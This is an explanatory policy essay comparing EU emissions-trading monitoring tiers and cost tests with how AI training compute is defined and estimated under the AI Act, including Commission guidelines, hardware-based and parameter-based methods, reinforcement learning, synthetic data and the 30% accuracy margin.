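The required precision rises with a site's emissions only up to 50,000 tonnes, because categories B and C have the same tiers for the same fuels. Category C operators differ mainly in that they have fewer permitted exceptions and must justify any exception more often. Above 50,000 tonnes, the permitted error in tonnes grows in proportion to emissions. To hold the 5-million-tonne plant to the same ±765 tonnes as the smallest category B site, the EU would have to require a precision of about 0.015%, far beyond what ordinary industrial meters can achieve.

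A site that grows from 49,000 to 51,000 tonnes also crosses a boundary and has to monitor its emissions more than three times as precisely. The authority can leave the plan unchanged if the operator shows that the site had not crossed the threshold in the past five years and won't cross it again, which protects a site that had one unusually busy year.

### Permission to use a lower tier

If the authority accepts that the required tier is technically infeasible or too expensive, a category C operator can go down one tier for its major streams, and a category A or B operator can go down up to two. For minor streams, operators can go down as far as tier 1. An operator can't go below tier 1 for a major or minor stream without leaving the tier system.

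Under Article 17, feasibility depends on whether the technique exists and whether the operator has the technical resources to meet the requirement in the time available. Cost is a separate question, so an operator can't call a meter infeasible just because it is expensive.

If an operator shows that even the reduced tier is infeasible or too expensive for now, the authority can agree to a still lower tier for a transitional period. The operator must also file a plan for when and how it will reach the reduced tier.

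Suppose the gas meter at the illustrative site has an uncertainty of ±4%. That meets tier 2 (±5%), two tiers below the required tier 4. The authority could accept this, but only if the operator first proved that a better meter was infeasible or unreasonably expensive.

Some sites cannot reach tier 1 for one of their streams at reasonable cost, and cannot measure the gas in the chimney either. Article 22 provides a fall-back method that lets the operator devise its own way of estimating emissions from that stream. Each year, the operator must assess the uncertainty of every parameter used to calculate its annual emissions, following an international standard, and include the results in its annual report. It must also show that the uncertainty of the whole site's emissions does not exceed ±7.5% in category A, ±5% in category B or ±2.5% in category C. A category B site that emits 200,000 tonnes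 a year could therefore be wrong by up to 10,000 tonnes in either direction.

Operators rarely use it. Only 31 installations did in 2024, according to the European Commission's *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), and they emitted about 2 million tonnes, or 0.2% of the emissions reported by all installations. A single Dutch site with a complex layout accounted for 52% of those 2 million tonnes, and the other 30 averaged about 32,000 tonnes each. The extra work probably deters some operators, since estimating the uncertainty of an entire site every year is much harder than showing that one meter meets its specification.

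### The unreasonable-cost test

Regulators often require companies to use the best technique available at "reasonable" cost, and then argue about what is reasonable. In Article 18 the European Commission replaces much of that argument with a formula. A cost is unreasonable if it exceeds the benefit, and for the quantity of a fuel the benefit is:

Annual benefit = (current uncertainty − limit of the new tier) × annual emissions of the stream × €80

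The emissions are the stream's average over the last three years, or a conservative estimate if the operator has no such data. The €80 is a fixed reference price for an allowance.

For the natural gas in the example, replacing a ±4% meter with one that meets tier 4 gives:

(4% − 1.5%) × 185,000 × €80 = 4,625 × €80 = €370,000 a year

The same improvement for a stream of 10,000 tonnes would remove 250 tonnes of uncertainty, worth €20,000 a year. For the gas oil, at 13,000 tonnes, it would be worth €26,000.

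To work out the cost, the operator adds running costs to the price of the equipment, spread over its economic life. Suppose a suitable metering system costs €200,000, lasts ten years and needs €10,000 of maintenance a year, which comes to €30,000 a year without interest. The operator would have to install it for the natural gas, where the benefit is more than 12 times the cost, but not for the gas oil or the 10,000-tonne stream. Article 8 still requires the best accuracy that an operator can reach at reasonable cost, so the operator should next look at tier 3 for the gas oil. Going from ±4% to ±2.5% would be worth €15,600 a year, which might pay for a simpler meter.

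The benefit depends on the new tier's uncertainty limit, so an operator gets no extra credit for buying a more accurate meter, such as one with an uncertainty of ±0.5%. If its present meter already achieves ±1.6%, the step to tier 4 is worth only 0.1% of 185,000 tonnes, or €14,800 a year. On the costs assumed here, the operator could then stay in tier 3, which seems sensible because the two meters would hardly differ.

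Many improvements have no direct effect on the measured quantity. An operator might replace a standard factor with laboratory analyses, take more samples, calibrate its instruments more often or tighten its data checks. The gain in percentage points is hard to state, so Article 18 sets the benefit at 1% of the stream's average annual emissions, multiplied by €80. For the natural gas, that is 1,850 tonnes, or €148,000 a year. For the 10,000-tonne stream it is €8,000, which might not cover weekly laboratory tests. The 1% is a convention and may be far from the real gain in a given case.

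Improvements that together cost up to €4,000 a year are never considered unreasonable, whatever the formula gives. For low-emission sites, the limit is €1,000. In the Commission's example, an operator chooses between a €40,000 meter and a €70,000 meter that reaches a higher tier. Over an assumed ten years, the extra €30,000 comes to €3,000 a year. If the authority counts only this extra cost, and the operator has no other improvements under way, the operator could not refuse the better meter on grounds of cost, however small the stream.

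The reference price has a large effect on who must upgrade, and an amendment of October 2023 raised it from €20 to €80. For a metering system that costs €30,000 a year and cuts uncertainty by 2.5 percentage points, the increase lowered the break-even point, where benefit equals cost, from 60,000 tonnes a year to 15,000. Operators can no longer use the cost of such a system to justify not upgrading streams between those two sizes.

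*Trends and projections in the EU-ETS in 2025* (Nissen, Cludius and colleagues, 2025) gives average market prices of €4.33 in 2013, €83.60 in 2023 and €64.76 in 2024. At those prices, the improved gas meter would have been worth about €20,000, €387,000 and €300,000 a year. Prices also fell by 29% over three months in early 2026, according to *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), a market report from ESMA, the EU's financial regulator. A meter lasts a decade or more, so a test tied to the current price could require one in the spring and no longer require it by the summer. The fixed price avoids that, but it drifts from the market price until someone amends the regulation, and in 2024 it was about a quarter too high.

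### Why precision rises with size

The cost of measuring a fuel does not grow in proportion to the amount burned. A meter for a large gas pipe costs more than one for a small pipe, but not 20 times more for 20 times the gas, and a laboratory charges the same to analyse a sample whatever the size of the stream it came from. The value of a given percentage improvement, by contrast, is proportional to the tonnes, because each tonne costs one allowance. Above some size, better measurement is worth its cost, and the break-even point is:

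Emissions at break-even = annual cost ÷ (uncertainty gained × price per tonne)

The Commission has in effect used the tiers in Annexes II and V to solve this equation roughly and in advance for whole classes of site, so operators do not each have to argue their own case. The cost test then corrects the classes where the tiers fit badly, mostly by lowering the requirement. A category B operator can use the formula to avoid tier 4, while a 49,000-tonne site in category A needs only tier 2, even though moving its gas meter from ±5% to ±1.5% would be worth €137,200 a year by the same formula. Articles 8 and 14 impose a general duty to improve accuracy at reasonable cost, which an authority could rely on to press for the better meter, but Annex V would not require it.

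The same reasoning explains why the rules are so relaxed about small streams. In the example, once the site has fitted its new gas meter, its gas emissions are uncertain by 1.7%, or about 3,070 tonnes. The gas oil is uncertain by 5% (650 tonnes) and the small stream by as much as 30% (600 tonnes). If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by about 3,200 tonnes, or 1.6%. Improving the gas oil to ±1.5% would reduce the total uncertainty by only about 60 tonnes, whereas replacing the gas meter reduced it from about 7,570 tonnes, so almost all of the improvement available to the site is in the largest stream.

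The formula values accuracy more highly than a strict economic calculation would. It counts the whole reduction in the 95% range as tonnes gained, although most errors are much smaller than the edge of the range. If errors follow a bell curve, narrowing the range by 4,625 tonnes reduces the average size of the error by about 1,900 tonnes. At the reference price, that is worth about €150,000, compared with €370,000 under the formula. Such errors are also not a pure loss, because the operator buys too many allowances when the meter reads high and too few when it reads low, and over many years the two would roughly balance.

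Random errors also matter little to the climate. If 1,000 sites each emitted 200,000 tonnes and measured them to ±4%, with independent errors, their combined emissions of 200 million tonnes would be uncertain by only about 0.13%, so the EU could check emissions against its cap quite well with mediocre meters.

The better reasons for paying so much for precision concern individual companies. Two competitors that emit the same amount should pay the same, but with ±4% meters their bills could easily differ by several per cent. A wide error range also makes it easier for an operator to hide a deliberate or careless error. If a gas meter is accurate to ±1.5%, a report that falls 4% below the gas supplier's invoices needs explaining, whereas at ±4% the operator can blame the meter. The formula is simple enough for an official to apply with a calculator, but it depends on the price of a tonne of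 emissions. Training compute has no such price, so a regulator that wanted tiers for AI models would need another way to decide how much accuracy is worth.

### What a tier leaves uncontrolled

A tier limits the uncertainty of one input. At the example site, the gas meter must be accurate to within ±1.5% and the laboratory must follow approved methods, but no rule limits the uncertainty of the resulting tonnes of CO2. The MRR limits the uncertainty of total emissions for sites that use the fall-back method, and for a few individual sources such as the catalytic crackers in oil refineries. Other operators may meet every tier without knowing how uncertain their annual total is. That uncertainty would be hard to calculate for an operator that uses standard factors from a table, because Annex II gives no uncertainty percentage for them.

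A tier is also weak protection against bias, an error that always goes in the same direction. Uncertainty by definition includes systematic effects, but an assessment can include only those that somebody has thought of. The guidance describes uncertainty as a combination of precision and "assumed accuracy". If the new gas meter reads 1% low from the day it is installed, it is still within the ±1.5% of tier 4, but the site reports 1,850 tonnes too few every year, or 9,250 tonnes over five years. Random errors of up to ±1.5% a year would partly cancel, leaving a five-year range of about ±6,200 tonnes around the correct total.

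Article 7 requires that reported emissions be "neither systematically nor knowingly inaccurate", so an operator that discovers the 1% error has to correct it even though the meter still meets its tier. Under Article 28, the operator must multiply each calibration result by a safety factor and compare it with the limit of the meter's tier at least once a year. If the adjusted result exceeds the limit, the operator must fix the problem and tell the authority. This check would catch a meter that has drifted by 4%, but perhaps not one that has drifted by 1%.

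The largest errors may have nothing to do with meters, as the Nordzucker case showed. A standard factor that is slightly too low is a bigger problem for the EU as a whole, because every operator that uses it makes the same error, so the errors don't cancel out across thousands of sites.

Tiers are separate from materiality, the threshold that a verifier applies to mistakes in the annual report. Under the EU's separate regulation on verification, an error is material if it reaches 5% of reported emissions in categories A and B, or 2% in category C. The verifier excludes the measurement uncertainty that the MRR permits and looks for omissions, wrong entries and misapplied methods. At the 200,000-tonne site, the threshold is 10,000 tonnes. If a clerk left one month of gas out of the spreadsheet, the report would be about 15,400 tonnes short. Even if the meter were flawless, the verifier could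 not pass the report unless the operator corrected it.

An operator can also miss its tier while staying well below the materiality threshold, so neither limit can replace the other. If the plan specifies ±1.5% and the meter achieves only ±4%, the effect on the total would probably stay below 7,400 tonnes. Even without a material error, the operator has departed from its approved plan, and the verifier should report it.

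### How many large sites miss the highest tier

In 2024, 97 category C installations failed to reach the highest tier for at least one input to a major source stream, according to the European Commission. They made up 17.1% of the category and were in 18 countries. The number in 2023 was 98.

The 17% is a share of sites, so it doesn't show how many tonnes are poorly measured. It includes a steelworks that analyses dozens of materials and misses tier 3 for the carbon content of one of them, as well as a power station with a meter that isn't accurate enough on its main fuel. A category C site can go down only one tier unless it has a transitional arrangement, so the power station's fuel would still be measured to within ±2.5%. The Commission doesn't break the figure down by input or reason.

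The formula suggests that cost is seldom the reason in the case of the main fuel. Improving accuracy from ±2.5% to ±1.5% on a stream of 500,000 tonnes is worth €400,000 a year, and few metering systems cost that much. Cost is a more plausible reason for the smaller major streams, or for laboratory work on materials that vary from load to load. At a site that emits 600,000 tonnes, for instance, a stream of 70,000 tonnes is too large to count as minor, but the same improvement would be worth only €56,000 a year. Technical obstacles, such as pipes with no straight run long enough for a good meter, probably explain much of the rest.

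The fourfold rise in the reference price should have weakened many claims of unreasonable cost, but the number of cases barely changed between 2023 and 2024. Category C operators report on improvements only every two years, and fitting a new meter may have to wait for a plant shutdown, so any effect could take a few years to appear. Alternatively, most of the 97 cases may never have been about cost.

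Category B installations must also use the highest tiers, but exceptions are probably more common among them than in category C. They can drop two levels where category C can drop only one, and their smaller streams make it easier to show that a cost is unreasonable. The Commission's report counts exceptions only for category C, however, and otherwise says only that most installations met their minimum tiers. The published figures therefore don't show how common exceptions are in category B, which has more than three times as many installations.

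## What counts as training compute and how it is estimated

An operator in the EU ETS lists its source streams before measuring them. An AI provider similarly has to list the sources of its training compute before reporting it, because developing a model now uses computation at several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the provider adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Providers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that an AI model writes for this purpose. A compute component is any part of the total that a provider estimates separately.

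Suppose a provider trains a model using 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, which it keeps private. The model passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the compute used to generate the synthetic data counts.

### Where the boundary lies

Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes in training compute all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of material. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise says that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly changed its parameters.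 This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the provider discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

Erben and colleagues proposed a different test in their study for the Joint Research Centre. A computation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Reinforcement learning counts because the model learns from attempts it generates in its current state. Generating synthetic data usually doesn't count, because a provider can store the data and later train a different model on it, just as it can with human-written text.

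| Compute component (illustration) | FLOP | Commission's rule | Erben and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Does not count |
| Total | | 1.05 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

Erben and colleagues also had practical reasons for excluding synthetic data generation. An auditor can't easily tell whether a model wrote a dataset, let alone which model. A company that bought synthetic text might report less compute than a rival that generated the same text itself. And the compute behind one useful sample depends on how many others the provider rejected, which could be nine or ninety-nine. The Commission resolved the last problem by counting every sample. Its rule also covers private data regardless of who made it, so a provider that buys data would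 presumably need the seller's figures. Auditors would still have trouble identifying synthetic data and the model that wrote it. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that the recital mentions synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to exclude it.

The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, since a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This creates an odd incentive to publish synthetic data. By publishing its dataset, the imaginary provider could arguably reduce its total from 1.05 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

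Counting discarded samples also makes record-keeping harder. If a model of the same size wrote 10 trillion tokens and the provider kept 1 trillion, the kept text would account for only 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and counting it alone would give a training total of 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The other 90% of the generation compute would have gone to text that the provider may have deleted, so estimating it requires a log made when the text was generated.

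Both approaches leave out failed experiments and the training of most helper models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers. They differ on models that a provider builds from other models. Erben and colleagues discuss a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single larger one. For practicality, they would by default count only the largest of the ten, giving a total of 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that a provider could hide compute this way. The European Commission would include the compute behind all the combined weights, giving a total of 10^26 FLOP.

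For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission uses a narrower total that includes only compute directly contributing to parameter updates. One model can therefore have two correct training-compute figures under the guidelines.

The Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry association, published its own principles in an *Issue Brief*. They exclude abandoned versions of a model and, like the Commission, recomputation, in which a chip calculates some intermediate results twice because storing them would take too much memory. The principles do not mention synthetic data. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, leaves synthetic data out of its totals, according to its 2025 article *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. A provider's declared figure and Epoch AI's may therefore measure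 different quantities.

Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. In the imaginary model, synthetic data is 19% of the Commission's total, so the provider could leave the whole component untracked even if it counted in principle. The MRR is much stricter. It limits de minimis streams at large sites to 2%, and the operator still has to estimate them. Leaving a component out can also only lower the total, whereas a poor estimate might be too high or too low.

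### Counting chips and hours

A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in theory, and utilisation is the share of it that training achieves. Suppose that the imaginary provider pre-trained its model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the number that Meta used for its Llama 3.1 405B model, and that the run took 10.7 days, or 924,480 seconds. The European Commission takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation:

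16,384 × 924,480 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The number of chips and the hours come from the provider's logs or cloud bill, and the peak speed comes from a data sheet. Utilisation is harder to determine because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database, gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

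Because the formula is a simple product, an error in utilisation passes straight through to the result. If the provider assumes 50% when the truth is 40%, its estimate is 25% too high. The next table keeps the other two components of the imaginary model fixed and uses the Commission's boundary:

| Assumed utilisation | Pre-training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
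| 35% | 5.2 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 40% | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^25 | Yes |

The total crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 37%, well inside the usual range. The assumed utilisation also affects whether the estimate reaches the threshold in one of the Commission's own examples, an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimated about 10^23 FLOP, right at the lower threshold. At 30%, the estimate would be about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it.

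Standard monitoring software also uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time in which a chip is doing any work. A chip can be busy 90% of the time and still achieve only 40% of its peak speed. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" (GPU is the usual name for this kind of chip), and a careless reader could take the number from the monitoring software. For the imaginary pre-training run, that would give 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the right answer.

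Providers usually work out the true share of peak speed by measuring how many tokens the cluster processes per second. They multiply this by the operations each token needs and divide by the peak speed of the chips. This is sensible, but the operations per token come from the model's architecture. A provider that puts the resulting share into the hardware formula gets back its architecture-based estimate, because the chips, hours and peak speed cancel out. The two methods then agree even if the count of operations is wrong.

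An independent check needs a figure from another source, such as the chips' power draw. *Flop around and find out LLM training workload size* estimated compute from power draw and data traffic on two older Nvidia chips, and its estimates differed from a software count by a median of 10.4%.

A chip's peak speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Moving from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed, so a provider that uses the wrong line of the data sheet will be off by a factor of about two. Precision affects the estimate only through the chip's speed, because the Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

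Chip-hours can also include work that doesn't count as training compute. A cloud bill covers crashed runs, abandoned versions and tests of the finished model. Recomputation is harder to separate because it happens inside the training run. If a provider recomputed the whole forward pass, which accounts for about a third of training operations, its chips would do about a third more work than it should report. Hardware failures matter much less. Clusters of 100,000 chips have a failure about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues, but failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

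### Counting operations

An architecture-based estimate, which Erben and colleagues call parameter-based, ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. For most language models:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations the chip performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip performs two operations, multiplying part of the input by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. In the backward pass, when the chip works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction, it performs four more. One multiplication and one addition pass the error back to the previous layer, and another pair finds the correction for the parameter itself. The imaginary model has 100 billion parameters, so if it read 10 trillion tokens in pre-training, the estimate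 is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the hardware figure.

Training tokens are counted each time they are used, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. The formula leaves out minor calculations, such as those that keep numbers within a workable range, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts any set of approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

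Long contexts are one case where the formula falls short. When a language model processes a token, it looks back at the earlier tokens in the same passage, in a step called attention. The comparisons between tokens use no parameters of their own, so the factor 6 doesn't cover them. In a standard design, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, where width is how many numbers represent each token. That means 24 × width² operations per token in the forward pass. A token looks back on average at half the context, and each look costs about 4 × width operations, or 2 × context × width altogether. Dividing one by the other gives:

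Extra compute ≈ context length ÷ (12 × width)

At Llama 3.1 405B's width of 16,384, passages of 8,000 tokens add about 4% to the simple formula's estimate, and passages of 131,000 tokens add about 67%. Erben and colleagues report that about 5% of its training used the longer passages and most of the rest used about 8,000 tokens, so the average addition should be about 7%. They estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap that is also about 7%. This is small but still more than the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum would allow. A model trained mostly on long documents would need the detailed calculation.

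Conventions for this correction differ as well. In Epoch AI's guide, the formula for an attention layer assumes that every token attends to the whole passage rather than only the part before it, which doubles the extra compute. A more serious problem is in a European Commission footnote, which limits the simple formula to models whose number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. By the calculation above, the width should be much larger than that, not the number of parameters. Taken literally, the footnote would allow the simple formula for a model with 100,000 parameters and a context of 131,000 tokens. This looks like a slip, and a provider that trains on long documents shouldn't rely on the footnote.

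Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, process each token with only a few of their sections, so the provider should count only the parameters that are active for each token. For a model with 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, counting all 500 billion would overstate the compute tenfold.

Providers also sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest, for example when they teach a finished language model to interpret images. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass and passes the error back, but the chip calculates no correction for it, so it needs four operations per token instead of six. If 90 billion of 100 billion parameters were frozen, each token would take 420 billion operations. The simple formula gives 600 billion, 43% too many.

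The formula does not work for some designs. Image models, for example, often apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so the compute they need depends on the picture's size. The formula's factor of 6 is also disputed for models that store each parameter in a single bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor for these models could fall to as little as 0.16, based on the energy each kind of operation uses. The Commission's rule that every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, points to a figure much closer to 6. If providers adopt this technique at scale, estimates based on the two readings could differ by a factor of up to 38.

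### How well the two methods agree

The best comparison covers 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information to use both methods. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They cite earlier work from 2022 that found the methods never differed by more than a factor of two.

Those two findings are hard to reconcile. If all 23 factors had been between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4, their standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.5. So unless the factors were ratios taken in a fixed order and some were below 1, the two estimates for at least one model must have differed by more than a factor of two. "Usually within a factor of two" is a safer summary.

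Agreement between the two figures does not show that either is right. For many published models, outsiders had to assume utilisation, and their guesses surely explain part of the spread. A provider with its own logs should do better. But where the developer calculated utilisation from the model's speed, the figures match partly because both use the same count of operations.

To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 18% above the lower one. The annex to their study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which would be 17% above it. They call the geometric mean conservative, but it is always below the higher estimate. A competent authority in emissions trading leans towards overstating emissions when data are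 missing, so it would be more likely to take the higher figure or ask why the two differ.

Experts disagree about which method should come first. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because a hardware-based estimate usually requires an assumption about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also calls counting operations more precise and often preferable, but accepts chip-days for a first assessment. Erben and colleagues would base regulation mainly on hardware, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a company's designs. They focus on what a regulator can check, while the other two groups focus mostly on accuracy. But the hardware method can't divide a chip's work among several techniques running at once, so it becomes less useful to regulators as a boundary rule gains exceptions.

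People without inside information estimate training compute far less accurately. Epoch AI's database gives each estimate one of three confidence levels, based on 90% intervals. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI rated its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without disclosing its training compute, as speculative. At that level, a true value of 10^25 FLOP could be estimated at anything from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute by comparing a model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This method can show whether a declared figure is plausible, but not whether it is accurate to within 30%, the margin in the Commission's guidelines.

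### How reinforcement learning changed the accounting

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A provider could therefore estimate the rest badly without much effect on the total. This was still roughly true of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Erben and colleagues estimate that its supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, used only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training.

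Reasoning models changed this because their developers use reinforcement learning to teach them to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute for this training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning that started at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up within about half a year. Growth that fast can't continue once reinforcement learning uses all the available chips, but by then reinforcement learning would already be a main component of total training compute. Hard figures are scarce, and Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods and how it divided its compute.

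The arithmetic is also different. In pre-training, the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, and learning from the result needs the full six. Suppose that the imaginary model wrote 5 trillion tokens of attempts and the provider trained it on half of them:

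Writing: 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Learning: 6 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Together these make up the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. A provider that applied the simple formula to the tokens it trained on would report 1.5 × 10^24 and miss 40% of the component.

The share can be far larger. The 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the total.

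Hardware-based estimates automatically include the compute used to generate text, but utilisation is less certain. Chips that generate text tend to spend more time waiting for memory than chips that pre-train, so they achieve a smaller share of their peak speed. If reinforcement learning ran at 15% utilisation and the provider applied the 40% from pre-training, it would overstate reinforcement learning compute by a factor of 2.7. Chips may also use 8-bit numbers for generating text and 16-bit numbers for training, sometimes at the same time. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format when the two can't be separated, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

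The compute used to generate synthetic data is even harder to estimate when another company owns the model that writes it. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's small model phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case because so much of its training data was synthetic. GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, wrote the text, and OpenAI hasn't published the model's size. A provider that buys text this way knows how many tokens it received but can only guess how many operations each one took.

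Other uses of compute fit the boundary rules poorly. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used other models to build practice environments with tasks, tools and scoring rules. Providers also use models to sort and filter their training data. Selecting good human-written text this way generates no synthetic data, but it improves the final model. The compute used for this selection would seem to count under the Commission's general rule, while Erben and colleagues would normally exclude it as data preparation.

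Even an exact count of training compute would add together kinds of compute that affect capability differently. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, after additional training that Epoch AI thinks used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer on each answer. Epoch AI believes the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pre-training. Emissions trading can convert different greenhouse gases into CO2 equivalent, but no comparable conversion exists between pre-training and reinforcement learning compute.

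### Which errors are largest

Some of the largest possible errors are mistakes of method. A provider can use the peak speed for the wrong number format, count inactive parameters, or read utilisation off a monitoring screen, and each mistake can change a component of the estimate by a factor of two or more. Anyone who sees the calculation written out can catch these mistakes. The remaining uncertainty is about the inputs, and it is larger for some inputs than for others.

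Suppose that the imaginary provider knows its pre-training compute to within ±5%, because it knows the parameters and tokens exactly and has corrected for attention. It knows reinforcement learning to within ±30%, since it logged only some of the attempts, and synthetic data to within ±50%, since it discarded most of the text. These percentages are assumptions. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the uncertainties are 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by:

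√(0.3² + 0.75² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.3, or 12% of 10.5

The true total would lie between about 9.2 × 10^24 and 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could be above or below the threshold. Halving the error in the pre-training estimate, which covers 57% of the compute, would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 1.29 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP. Halving the error in the estimate for synthetic data, the smallest component, would reduce it to 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider with good records of pre-training therefore gains most by improving its records of the other components. At the gas-burning site in the emissions example, by contrast, almost all of the uncertainty came from the largest source stream, so the operator could concentrate on one meter.

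The choice of boundary affects the total more than any of these. Excluding synthetic data lowers the total by 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.5 times the combined uncertainty of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model built from several others, the choice could change the total by a factor of ten.

The sources of error would rank differently by size for an outsider. Someone who knew the number of chips and the hours they ran, but had to guess utilisation between 30% and 50%, would be uncertain by ±1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training alone, which is more than the provider's uncertainty about the whole model.

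## What current AI laws ask of compute estimates

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but does not explain how a provider should calculate its total. The European Commission provided a method in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that calculates differently would need a good reason.

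Article 53(5) of the Act lets the Commission adopt binding rules on how providers measure and calculate the compute they record in their technical documentation, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. The guidelines were not adopted under this power.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but apparently left its compute rules unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. None of the listed changes concerns training compute, and the summary still gives 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model.

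### The 30% margin

A provider may use any method to estimate compute if the result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, for example before training has finished. The same margin applies after training, when the provider has its logs. Providers should also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

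The guidelines give no confidence level for the 30%, and without one the limit has no definite meaning. If errors follow a bell curve, the most plausible readings compare as follows:

| How often the true value should lie within ±30% | Equivalent range at the 95% level used in emissions trading |
|---|---|
| 68% of the time (one standard deviation) | ±59% |
| 90% of the time (the level Epoch AI uses) | ±36% |
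| 95% of the time | ±30% |

A provider whose estimate is uncertain by ±50% at the 95% level would comply under the first reading but not the other two. The 30% could also be a limit that the error must never exceed, which would be stricter still.

The words "best judgement" loosen the rule further. An operator in the EU ETS has to show that its meter meets the limit, whereas a provider only has to believe that its estimate does. If a reported figure later proves 40% too low, the provider hasn't necessarily departed from the guidelines. The Commission would have to decide from the recorded assumptions whether the belief was reasonable, which would be hard if the provider kept poor notes.

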